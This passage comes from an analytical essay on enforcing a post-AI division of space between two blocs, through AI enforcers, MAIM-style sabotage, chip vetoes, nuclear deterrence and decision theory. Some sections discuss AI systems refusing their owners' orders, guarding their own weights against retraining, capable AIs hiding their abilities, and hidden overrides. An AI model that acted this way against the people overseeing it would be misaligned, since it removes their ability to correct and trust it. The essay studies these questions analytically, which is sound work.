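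B's device would deter A only while it could still hurt A. Some definitions of a decisive advantage require A to have a counter to everything B can do, and in that case A can disable the device before taking B's half. If the device survives and can do enough damage to deter A, A's advantage was not decisive.

### A jointly built enforcer

The most ambitious proposal, from Forethought, is an impartial military that both blocs would build together but neither would control. AI systems would command it, enforce the deal's terms and otherwise keep order, and it would be strong enough to deter a breach. Unlike a system with a merged objective, it would not have to manage either half of space or help either bloc's plans succeed.

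People have never been able to build such a force, partly because any enforcer strong enough to be useful is also worth capturing. Its generals might take bribes or seize power for themselves. Forethought thinks AI commanders could avoid this because both sides would design their motives together, and could in principle make those motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. No one can yet make an AI's motives tamper-proof or easy to verify, so one side might hide a flaw in the design and wait years before using it.

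The force would also have to stay stronger than A. If it started ten times as strong as A but never grew, and A's strength doubled every year, A would overtake it in less than four years. The blocs could give it a share of their output, but A could stop contributing once it felt strong enough. To avoid depending on the blocs, the force would need its own factories, energy and research. It would then hold the decisive advantage itself, and neither bloc could correct it if its design was wrong.

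### The same devices can enforce threats

A device that makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible. Suppose Bloc A threatens to strip a thousand galaxies that B wants untouched unless B gives up part of its share. B might refuse, expecting A to back down, because carrying out the threat would use up A's resources and gain it nothing once B had refused. If A has already handed the decision to a machine that nobody can stop, B can no longer expect A to back down.

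In *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay that introduced Annie and Bob, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things of the same size, or take far fewer resources to produce. Suppose one unit spent on suffering does as much harm as 100 units spent on flourishing do good. If threats consumed 1 per cent of the 10,000 units, the harm would outweigh all the good from the other 99 per cent.

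On another kind of view, there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, so adding more good things cannot make up for a growing amount of suffering.

Threats can also do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied the problem closely. Little has been published on it, partly because researchers fear giving people ideas for threats.

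*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives one reason to hope that promises will be easier to verify than threats. Proving that an AI system will do as its owner says may take long inspections, with help from both sides. A party would gladly help verify a promise made to it but has little reason to help prove a threat against it, much as a kidnapper cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

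The exception is simple machinery, which B may understand without inspecting it. A bomb with a timer is easier to explain than an AI system that can judge whether a grieving mind counts as suffering. Crude devices therefore work well for threats but not for complicated deals.

The blocs could reduce the danger by agreeing that neither may install an irreversible device without the other's approval, and by approving only devices that enforce the split and the ban. Any arbiter they built could refuse to certify threats. But to enforce the approval rule, they would have to detect secret devices. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

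## Keeping every party from gaining a decisive advantage

Treaties, forfeits and automatic penalties all weaken once Bloc A is stronger than anyone who might use them against it. The blocs could avoid this by making sure that neither ever gains a decisive advantage. They would grow at the same pace, monitor each other and respond to small breaches with small penalties. Forethought calls this "iterative growth". The blocs make a long series of small promises instead of one enormous promise that A must keep after it has won. Each bloc keeps its promises because it expects to gain more from further cooperation than from cheating now.

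This works only if each bloc can see the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both blocs are patient enough to care about later cooperation. American and Soviet arms control rested on similar conditions. Satellites and inspectors let each side count the other's missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that neither side could strike and escape retaliation. Forethought suggests that two AI powers might also each give the other a way to disable its systems. Either power would then need a much larger lead to gain from a breach.

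### How much patience a balance needs

Suppose each bloc gets 5 units per period while both cooperate. A bloc that cheats gets 8 units once, but the other then retaliates and both get 2 units in every later period. The discount factor, δ, is the value a bloc places on a unit next period compared with a unit now. Cooperation is worth 5/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more, meaning that the bloc values the next period at least half as much as this one.

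If cheating also has a probability q of winning outright, and winning gives the cheater 10 units in every later period, then cheating is worth 8 + (2 + 8q)δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation then holds only if δ is at least 3/(6 − 8q).

| Chance that cheating wins outright | Lowest discount factor at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.75 |
| 35% | 0.94 |
| 37.5% or more | No discount factor is high enough |

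If a cheat has at least a 37.5 per cent chance of ending up with 10 units per period rather than 2, it can expect at least the 5 per period it would get by cooperating, plus 3 extra units at the start. Above this limit, patience no longer protects the deal and becomes a reason to cheat, and a bloc that wants galaxies full of minds for billions of years is very patient. If A's utility is logarithmic, the limit rises to about 57 per cent, because falling from 5 units to 2 hurts more than rising from 5 to 10 helps.

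Slow detection also weakens the deal. If B takes four periods to notice that A is cheating, A collects 8 units in each, and δ must be at least 0.84 even if cheating can never win outright. Forethought worries that a party could build up the key technologies in secret, which would make detection slow and a breach more likely to be decisive.

A balance does not maintain itself either. On the hyperbolic growth curve that Forethought uses for economies in which machines do all the work, small differences in size keep widening. Suppose bloc A starts with 51 per cent of the two blocs' combined output and bloc B with 49 per cent, and they do not trade. By the time A has grown 500-fold, it is about 21 times as large as B. To stay balanced, the blocs would have to keep slowing down whichever one was ahead.

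Forethought thinks physical growth is easier to slow than improvements in AI software, because other countries can see it. One country could pledge to build only a certain number of power stations each year, keep the pledge, and see whether its rival does the same. But a party that secretly sped up its software progress might overtake its rival before the rival found out. Forethought still sees some hope, because spies would probably notice the speedup. Few leaders would want an economy that doubles every six months anyway, because they have a lot to lose if the present order changes.

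### Threats of sabotage

The blocs could also protect a balance of power by sabotaging any AI project that threatened it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals might start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this to happen by default, since no great power would let a rival build an AI that could end its independence. Their proposals, such as placing data centres far from cities, are meant to make it less dangerous.

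Sabotage has an advantage over any penalty that comes after A has won, because B would act while A was still vulnerable. But the less B loses by sabotaging A, the smaller the risk that would give B reason to do it. On the figures used earlier, a war in which B loses 500 units is worth fighting once B's chance of losing its half passes about 10 per cent. If B lost only 100 units through sabotage, and the sabotage reliably worked, B would have reason to use it once that chance passed about 2 per cent. B would then attack many projects that were almost certainly harmless.

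It would also have to know what A was doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can count chips and data centres but may miss advances in algorithms, which can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals. A state may miss such an advance and lose everything, or mistake a new cloud service for a bid for dominance and start a war. If each of two blocs has even a 2 per cent chance per year of a false alarm that leads it to attack, the chance of at least one such attack within twenty years is about 55 per cent.

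Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would face them with or without MAIM. That fairly answers anyone who blames the proposal for the danger, but it doesn't help the blocs tell a threat from a false alarm.

The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about where to draw the line. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line and add that some vagueness is tolerable. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Abecassis thinks autonomous research might produce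 superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. If Abecassis is right, B would have to draw the line earlier, at research that looks much more like ordinary work.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives up or rivals destroy the project, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the work and reveal its intentions.

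Such protection might eventually succeed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the regime needs security strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, leaving only the threat of missile strikes, the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify.

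### Limits on chips and a joint laboratory

Aarne and Petrie describe gentler ways to keep rivals level, several of which rely on the hardware guarantees they propose for AI chips. The blocs could cap the computing power that goes into each model or the total each bloc owns. Neither cap would stop progress in algorithms, so a bloc with better algorithms could still pull ahead. The blocs could instead cap what models can do, but they would need tests that a model could not fool.

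Another option is a mutual veto. Each bloc's chips would stop working unless the other bloc regularly renewed their licences, so B could stop A without bombing anything. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use such a veto mainly as leverage, to make the state in the lead slow down or share its technology. They also warn that a party that secretly freed its own chips from the licence requirement could refuse to renew its rival's licences, turning a small lead into an overwhelming one.

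In their model, whether a party would break an agreement depends heavily on its values. Cooperation is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and both losing the race and a catastrophe for both sides are worth 0. D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and W is the chance that the first party to cheat wins if it does not. Cheating is better than cooperating only if U × (1 − D) × W is greater than 1. If U is 1.5 and D is 10 per cent, W must be above about 74 per cent.

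For a bloc that values every unit equally, 10,000 units are worth twice as much as 5,000, so U is 2 and a 56 per cent chance of victory is enough to make cheating worthwhile. For a bloc with logarithmic utility, U is only about 1.08, and cheating is not worthwhile even if victory is certain. The risk of catastrophe helps deter cheating in both cases. If safety research removed that risk, the bloc that values every unit equally would cheat whenever its chance of victory was above 50 per cent.

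Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement to inspect chips may be more stable than one that relies on locks in the chips to enforce the rules. If one side breaches an inspection agreement, the other can start racing at once, which keeps W near one half. With locked chips, a bloc that breaks its own locks can race freely while its rival is still trying to remove the locks on its chips.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to build the world's best AI laboratory together. They reject disarmament because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the cures and wealth it would bring, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools. Sharing a model costs almost nothing, since both countries can run copies of it. But either could secretly keep a better model and share a worse one. If both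 put their best researchers and most of their money into one laboratory, each would know that it had the best model.

The laboratory would make two versions of each model, one adapted to each country's values. The countries would also divide inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. A country with one ten-thousandth of the other's inference compute could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of a model.

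The plan protects a balance only while the joint laboratory stays ahead. Bloc A could take the shared model home and secretly use it to develop a successor. Dividing computing power equally would slow that work, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that hardware guarantees could help verify that nobody develops advanced AI elsewhere. They call a shared project a significant political demand but think it might grow out of earlier agreements to share models or exchange vetoes.

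A country that expects to win has little reason to accept any of this. It would rather keep its lead and promise not to threaten its rivals. Aarne and Petrie think the countries that are behind may do better to insist on a balance early, while they still have military and economic leverage, because they will be too weak to bargain by the time unforeseen weapons appear.

### Rules for space

Expansion into space could also end a balance of power on Earth. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought says the main uncertainty is how strongly a race into space would favour the leader. A country with 60 per cent of world output would lock in its lead without widening it if it could seize 60 per cent of the solar system, but its moderate lead would become dominance if it could seize more than 90 per cent.

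Forethought suggests banning the ownership of some space resources, or requiring many countries to approve before anyone uses them. The rules could be written to take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent the size of Earth's. New laws could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for verified scientific missions. Diplomats might meet little resistance in adding such clauses, since most governments think large-scale settlement is decades away. But for the same reason, governments don't discuss the question seriously. The United States also currently takes a permissive view of private companies extracting resources in space.

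The blocs' deal already divides space equally, but equal territory would not give them equal power. A would cover its half with factories, power plants and computers, while B would leave its half alone. Even if both kept the deal perfectly, A would end up with 5,000 units of industry and B with 5,000 units of wilderness, giving A the decisive advantage the balance was supposed to prevent.

B could use a tenth of its half for factories and defences, but A would still be ahead by ten to one. B's tenth might be enough if defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, but nobody knows whether it is. A could instead agree to keep its armed forces small. Aarne and Petrie discuss such a cap and note that a large fleet of civilian drones could quickly become a military one. A's mining machines would raise the same concern.

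### Whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage

This effort would be unnecessary if no country could dominate the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes two opposing views on this. Under the "dominance doctrine", a small lead in automated AI research compounds until nobody can catch up. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work, but no country prevails over all others. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible, and add that rivals might expect any such advantage to be temporary.

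Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this case in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. They argue that AI's power to give a country total dominance will be limited as long as its rival can absorb an attack and still strike back.

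An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose the country has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten, and a single surviving submarine might carry a hundred warheads or more.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, more than physics, has kept such an attack out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender can always afford to add missiles. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 by automating design, testing and paperwork, while a country without advanced AI still paid $1 million for each missile, the attacker would gain the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military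 hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, though in this example that would only bring the interceptor down to the price of a missile. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending at two American rocket companies.

The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would search for submarines by their faint wakes, underwater drones would follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. These projects would probably take years, and rivals would see many of them coming. That would give a threatened country time to respond, though Pimpale expects some responses, such as larger arsenals and shorter decision times, to be dangerous.

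Even a perfect nuclear deterrent would not fully protect the compromise. It could stop A from conquering B, because B would fight for its survival. But if A sent mining machines to B's half of space, B would have to threaten nuclear war over galaxies where nobody lives, and A might not believe the threat.

A country could also become dominant without a war, by outgrowing everyone else. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 per cent to about 70 per cent. The main objection is that technology spreads. An American AI system would earn the most by working with factories, materials and workers all over the world, so many of the new machines would be in other countries, such as Germany, and would build their successors there.

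One reader of Forethought's essay replied that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could get inside. A head start of years, or perhaps only months, might then let even a small country get far ahead unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This reply is strong for scientific secrets but weaker for machines, because a buyer can take a machine apart to learn how it works.

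Parties could also gain a decisive advantage by forming an alliance. If 51 of 100 equal parties traded only with each other, they could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of ending up among those 25 might discourage the first group from forming. But Forethought points out that a shared ideology, or promises that AI makes credible, could hold the winning group together. A balance among many parties therefore needs rules about coalitions as well as limits on each party.

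The evidence does not settle the dispute, but the blocs can act without resolving it. B's half is at risk if A has even a modest chance of breaking away, and some limits, such as matching pledges on power stations, would do little harm if it turned out that A had no chance.

### What a balance does for the compromise

A lasting balance of power would preserve both blocs' bargaining power. With logarithmic utility, the surplus from a deal is largest when each bloc is equally likely to win, and Forethought shows that the expected surplus shrinks as the blocs learn who is likely to win. If they keep the odds near even, they can revisit the terms repeatedly and both will still have good reason to agree.

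The blocs could therefore leave some questions open. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. The blocs could review what counts as a suffering mind in the same way, without B fearing that A would dictate the answer.

But equal power does not ensure that the terms last. B's later leaders might lose interest in wilderness and sell their half to A, or both blocs might agree to drop the ban. A balance also ends when whatever sustains it runs out. The South, for example, lost its veto in the US Senate when no new slave states were ready to join.

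The ban is especially vulnerable because A could break it inside its own half without taking anything from B. In the worked example, B would still receive 5 units per period, but would receive only 2 if it punished A by ending cooperation. B would therefore punish A this way only if it valued stopping the suffering at more than 3 units per period and expected the punishment to work. A might guess that B would only protest. B could more credibly threaten smaller penalties, such as a partial halt to trade, but A could accept them to keep the cheap labour.

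Distance will eventually make both terms harder to police. Light from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to reach Earth. If A broke the deal there, a response from Earth would arrive at least 5 million years later. B could respond sooner only if it had already stationed forces in the half of space it wanted to leave empty.

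## The argument that nothing binds a winner

Most devices for holding the blocs to their deal stop working once one of them has won. A sceptic could turn this pattern into a general argument:

1. Nobody can make a party with a decisive advantage pay for a breach.
2. Such a party can remove any device that others built to stop it.
3. It would gain, by its own standards, from breaking the deal.

The sceptic concludes that the winner will break the deal. If so, signing it might still prevent a war, but the loser should expect nothing from it afterwards.

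A simpler version of this argument appears in *Leviathan* (1651), where Thomas Hobbes has a Fool argue that it is reasonable to break any agreement when doing so benefits him. Hobbes answers that people who do this cannot count on anyone to accept them as allies, and that nobody survives for long alone. That is a good answer for ordinary people, but a party with a decisive advantage doesn't need allies.

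### What a winner still needs from the loser

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* has a model of when a much stronger party will leave a weaker one anything. Humans and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and the AI keeps the rest. Four quantities describe the AI's position:

- **Capability (κ)** is how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
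- **Independence (θ)** is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps if humans stop supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure.
- **Cost of conflict (γ)** is how much humans could destroy if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.
- **Care (α)** is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare for its own sake.

Mohseni asks whether humans end up at least as well off as they were before AI. Their payoff from a share x of resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are for humans. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so they now need a share of 1/s to be equally well off. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for them, a tenth is enough.

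An AI that does not care about humans at all will give up resources only in return for the extra output that human cooperation brings. This extra output is a fraction 1 − θ of the total, where θ is the AI's independence, the fraction it could produce alone. Exchange alone can therefore protect humans only if θ is less than 1 − x, where x is the larger of the share they need to be as well off as before and the share they need to keep working. If x is a tenth, θ must be below 90 per cent. The AI's capability does not affect this condition, because greater capability raises its output with and without cooperation in the same proportion.

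The AI's fear of damage can partly make up for a lack of dependence. In general, the AI prefers an agreement to a breakdown only if the human share is below 1 − θ + γ.

The model also applies to people who control AI. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool with no aims of its own, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else. Bloc A can then take the place of the AI, and Bloc B the place of the humans. But the standard here is whether A keeps the deal. B holds 10 units today, so A could leave B as well off as before with 10 units out of 10,000 and still have broken the deal.

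A would prefer an even split to a breakdown only if the output it would lose without B's cooperation and the output B could destroy together exceed half of A's potential output. If each loss were 20 per cent, A would leave B at most 40 per cent. After a decisive victory, both losses are close to zero.

Even real dependence may not help B much. Mohseni shows that a party with all the bargaining power gives its partner only enough to keep it working, or to match what the partner would have after a breakdown. If several similar groups can supply what A needs, they will undercut one another until none of them gains from the trade. B therefore has leverage only if it alone controls something A needs. American farmers once depended on horses in this way, but most of the country's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

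B may also not notice that it is losing leverage. In another part of the model, humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs are fairly rare and can easily hide their ability, all of them do so, including those that mean no harm. A Bloc A that intended to keep its word would have the same reason to hide its lead, so B could not treat secrecy as proof of bad faith.

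### How much the winner would have to care

Once the stronger party no longer needs or fears the weaker one, only its care for the weaker party protects that party. Mohseni proves that the level of care, α, must then be at least κx/(κx + b), where x is the share the weaker party needs and b (about 0.63) is its payoff before AI. The table uses x = 0.1.

| Capability of the stronger party | Least care required under any bargaining rule | Care required if the stronger party has all the bargaining power |
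|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The trend holds whatever units are used to measure each side's payoff, though the exact figures change. As capability grows, the stronger party gives up more of its own goal for each unit it leaves to the weaker one, so the required care approaches 1. At 1, the stronger party wants only what the weaker one wants.

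This result assumes that the stronger party's goal is insatiable, so that the value it gets from an extra unit of resources keeps growing relative to what the weaker party would get. If, from the second row on, resources became more productive for the weaker party at the same pace, the figure in the last column would stay at 0.73.

Many people have wants that they can fully satisfy, so Mohseni's assumption may fit them less well than it fits some AI systems. But it fits Bloc A, which always has a use for more minds. Bloc B wants only most of space left untouched. If "most" means 90 per cent, B would have no use for the last 1,000 units if it won, but it would still want 4,000 of the 5,000 it had promised to A.

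### Why a monopolist might hold back

The economist Thompson (2025) is more hopeful in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. Thompson imagines a superintelligent AI that wants the zinc that people mine but does not care about the people, who can neither punish it nor escape to a rival. In each period the AI can buy zinc, take some of it as a tax, or steal all of it.

Stealing yields S in the first period but only s in every later one, because people who have lost everything mine little zinc. Taxing yields T every period, which is less than S but more than s. Buying yields the least, so the AI never buys. If δ is the value the AI places on the next period relative to this one, taxing is at least as good as stealing when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. With payoffs of 10, 6 and 1 for S, T and s, δ must be at least about 0.44. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be much more patient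 than that.

Such a ruler might even limit its own power. If it fixed its tax rate, people would know how much they could keep and might mine more, so the ruler could collect more zinc while taking a smaller share.

Thompson also considers an AI with only one chance to steal. People can respond by mining just enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance, since nobody can steal zinc that is still in the ground. The idea comes from research on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI doesn't care about the future.

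Unfortunately, Bloc B's half, unlike a mine with workers, consists of galaxies where nobody produces anything. Seizing them would not reduce what A could get from them later, so s equals S and the condition becomes 0 ≥ S − T, which is false whenever the tax takes less than everything. Patience therefore gives A no reason to hold back. B cannot withhold the galaxies as miners can withhold their work, because the galaxies already exist.

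Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them in pursuing its goals, and suggests that people could pay it to do less harm. But B would have only 1 unit to offer A in return for the 5,000 that A would give up.

Under this argument, B's people still have some protection if A finds their work useful. But they might live comfortably as taxpayers while A's machines dismantle the wilderness they had bargained for.

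The same gap appears in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, where Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI could then make many small trades, so that each side expects to gain more from future trade than from war. They do not think the two sides could instead sign a contract not to destroy each other, because it would be too large for courts to enforce and the side destroyed by a breach could not sue. The even split is a contract of this kind, and small trades would restrain A only while B had something to sell.

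The sceptic is therefore right, almost by definition, that nobody can force a winner to keep its side of the agreement. But A has to be confident that its advantage is decisive before breaking the agreement. On the earlier figures, a party with logarithmic utility would need to be more than 92 per cent sure that no guarantor or hidden weapon could still reach it, while a party that values every unit equally would need to be only slightly more than half sure.

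### A winner whose power lies in its machines

The sceptic also assumes that the winner can remove any device that constrains it. This seems obvious for a court or a foreign garrison, but less obvious when the device is the winner's own source of power.

Suppose that, by the time A pulls ahead, AI systems run all its fleets, factories and laboratories, and every one of them keeps to the deal. A's president orders the fleet to seize B's half, and the fleet stays where it is. For B to be safe, all of these conditions must hold:

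- The systems keep to the deal reliably, even when clever people try to trick or persuade them.
- Nobody in A has another system, hidden or in storage, that is powerful enough to matter and free of the deal's terms.
- A's people cannot retrain the systems, and cannot seize B's half without them.
- The systems do not hand over inventions that people could use for a seizure on their own.
- Every new system that they help to build keeps the same terms.
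- A cannot change what the terms mean by choosing who interprets them.

Patell and Guest discuss most of these difficulties and regard reliable refusal as an unsolved problem. They suggest that each system in the chain of successors should help build another only if the new one will carry the same guarantee, which they expect to be harder than controlling a single system. If each of the six conditions had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be about 53 per cent.

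As with a merged objective, all of this must be in place before A's advantage becomes decisive.

The conditions are easier to meet if the systems also guard the deal, as a merged objective would lead them to do. They would protect their own weights from retraining and watch for anyone building a replacement. Forethought argues that a dominant institution run by AI could easily watch everyone who might threaten it, because its loyal systems would far outnumber all other people and machines. A few engineers with an unrestricted model would then face almost all of their own bloc's power. But A's citizens would live under surveillance that their leaders could not call off.

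If all six conditions hold, it is no longer clear who has won. A's leaders cannot get their way on B's half, so they do not have a decisive advantage over B, however large their economy is. The AI systems do have a decisive advantage, but they do not want to break the deal.

The sceptic's argument works only if the same party can break the deal and would gain from doing so. A's people would gain, but only the systems could break the deal, and they would not gain from it, at least if keeping the deal is part of their goal. We think of "the winner" as one party only because people usually control the weapons they own.

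Mohseni anticipates this move. If a law still binds the strong after the weak have lost their leverage, something must enforce it. The enforcer is either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about the weak, or a constraint inside the strong party's AI, which is a form of alignment. Either way, B must now trust an AI instead of A's government.

That is correct, but the swap may still be a good one. Engineers cannot yet reliably inspect and design an AI system's goals, but they might learn to, and nobody today can do this for the wishes of a government that will take office in thirty years. Both blocs also have reason to check the systems, because both lose if the systems turn out to have strange goals of their own. But a secret override that obeys A's president would harm only B, so B would have to find it without A's help.

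### What keeping the deal costs the winner

Suppose instead that A's leaders are free to do as they like. How much they would gain from a breach, if anything, depends on how they value resources.

If A's utility is logarithmic, honouring the even split reduces it from 4 to 3.70, or by about 7.5 per cent. If A values every unit equally, honouring the split halves its utility.

A would lose much less by keeping a smaller promise. The table shows how much A would lose by leaving B various shares. The last column compares the blocs' gain over having no deal with their gain from an even split, as of the signing, when neither knew who would win. This comparison assumes that both have logarithmic utility and that each promises to leave the loser the stated share.

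| Share left to the loser | Cost to a winner that values every unit equally | Cost to a winner with logarithmic utility, out of 4 | Part of the even split's benefit that each bloc gets at the signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 units | 0.004 | 59% |
| 10% | 1,000 units | 0.046 | 87% |
| 25% | 2,500 units | 0.125 | 96% |
| 50% | 5,000 units | 0.301 | 100% |

With logarithmic utility, a guarantee of 1 per cent gives the blocs more than half the benefit of an even split, and honouring it reduces the winner's utility by about one seventieth as much as an even split would. This is because going from 1 unit to 100 makes an enormous difference to the loser, while going from 10,000 units to 9,900 hardly affects the winner.

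A may also lose little by keeping the ban on suffering minds. If suffering labourers would make A's economy 2 per cent more productive, giving them up would reduce its output by about 2 per cent, or less than 0.01 in logarithmic utility. A would lose more if its rivals had used the same minds to extort concessions, but once A has won, it has no rivals left to respond to.

Moral uncertainty could lead A to leave some resources for B's aims even without a promise. Suppose A's leaders think there is a 1 per cent chance that B's moral view is right, and they weight the two views by their probabilities. If value under each view rises with the logarithm of the resources devoted to its aims, the best division gives B's aims 1 per cent. If value instead rises in proportion to resources, the best division gives everything to A's aims.

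A winner that cared only about resources would still break the 1 per cent guarantee, because it would gain 0.004 by doing so. The figures show how strong another motive would have to be to outweigh the gain from breaking a guarantee.

### Keeping a promise for its own sake

One such motive is a belief that breaking promises is wrong. A winner with logarithmic utility would keep the even split if it valued keeping its word at more than 0.30 on the scale above, and the 1 per cent guarantee if that value were more than 0.004. Many people keep a promise even when doing so means giving up more than a thousandth of what they have.

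A bloc that values every unit equally would have to value keeping its word as much as half of all the minds it could ever create. Most people who take promises seriously also think a promise can lapse when enough lives are at stake, and A's leaders could sincerely believe that trillions of flourishing lives are at stake here. They would keep the deal only if they saw a promise as binding no matter how much good breaking it would do. A bloc whose whole aim is to maximise something is less likely than most to see promises that way.

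The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even a purely self-interested party has reason to keep its agreements. As Darwall (2022) summarises the argument, people who always maximise their own utility will often end up with less of it than people who keep mutually beneficial agreements, because others will often make such agreements only with people who keep them. Gauthier concludes that rational agents should adopt "constrained maximization", which means keeping a mutually beneficial agreement even when they would gain by breaking it. According to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009), this applies only to a fair scheme of cooperation, and Gauthier has a distinctive view of what counts as fair. A victorious A might use that condition to justify breaking the agreement, arguing that an even split is unfair when its own machines built nearly everything.

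Parfit (2001) points out that it would be better still to appear trustworthy and then break promises whenever that was to one's advantage. Gauthier answered that people are too "translucent" for this, meaning that others can sometimes see their true intentions.

How translucent A must be again depends on how it values resources. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, and B always keeps its word and recognises a sincere partner. If A is insincere, B discovers this with some probability and refuses to sign. If B doesn't discover it, they both sign, and A gets its half if it loses and takes everything if it wins.

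| | Logarithmic utility | Every unit valued equally, and a contest destroys 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A is sincere | 3.70 | 5,000 |
| A is insincere, and B discovers it | 2.00 | 4,950 |
| A is insincere, and B does not discover it | 3.85 | 7,500 |
| Chance of discovery above which sincerity pays | 8% | 98% |

A bloc with logarithmic utility should be sincere even if B is bad at detecting insincerity, because it would lose a lot if caught and gain little by cheating. A bloc that values every unit equally should bluff unless B can detect insincerity almost perfectly.

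### The hitchhiker who has reached town

Even when a party benefits from signing an agreement sincerely, it must still decide whether to keep the agreement if it wins. Parfit's best-known example of this problem is a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver offers to take the traveller to town for a payment on arrival. The traveller has no money until then and cannot lie convincingly. If the traveller expects to refuse to pay once in town, the driver will notice and drive away. But once in town, the traveller gains nothing more by paying.

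Bloc A after victory is like the traveller after reaching town. Under causal decision theory, which compares actions only by what they cause, A should not keep the agreement, because keeping it cannot change whether B signed. Parfit accepts that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. In one of his examples, a man takes a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber's threats will not work on him. Taking the drug is sensible, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

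Other decision theories support paying. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other people may already have predicted. A traveller who follows it pays, because a traveller predicted to refuse would have been left in the desert. If A won and reasoned this way, it would give B its half even though B could no longer enforce the agreement.

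This reasoning works only if B's decision to sign depended on an accurate prediction of what A would do, which is doubtful because B may have had enough reason to sign anyway. With logarithmic utility and even odds, B's expected utility is 2 without a deal. With a deal, B gets 3.70 if it wins and keeps its word. If A wins, B gets 3.70 if A keeps its word and 0 if A cheats. B should therefore sign unless it is more than 92 per cent sure that A would cheat if it won. A could then reason that B would have signed with almost anyone, so A's honesty made little difference to whether it got the deal.

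If B values every unit equally and a contest would destroy 1 per cent of the prize, B should refuse when it sees more than a 2 per cent chance of cheating. This caution gives A a much better reason to be honest, provided that B can judge A's intentions. But B would have to predict a whole bloc's decisions decades ahead, which is harder than the driver's task of judging from one person's face what they will do that afternoon.

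### Losing the motive after winning

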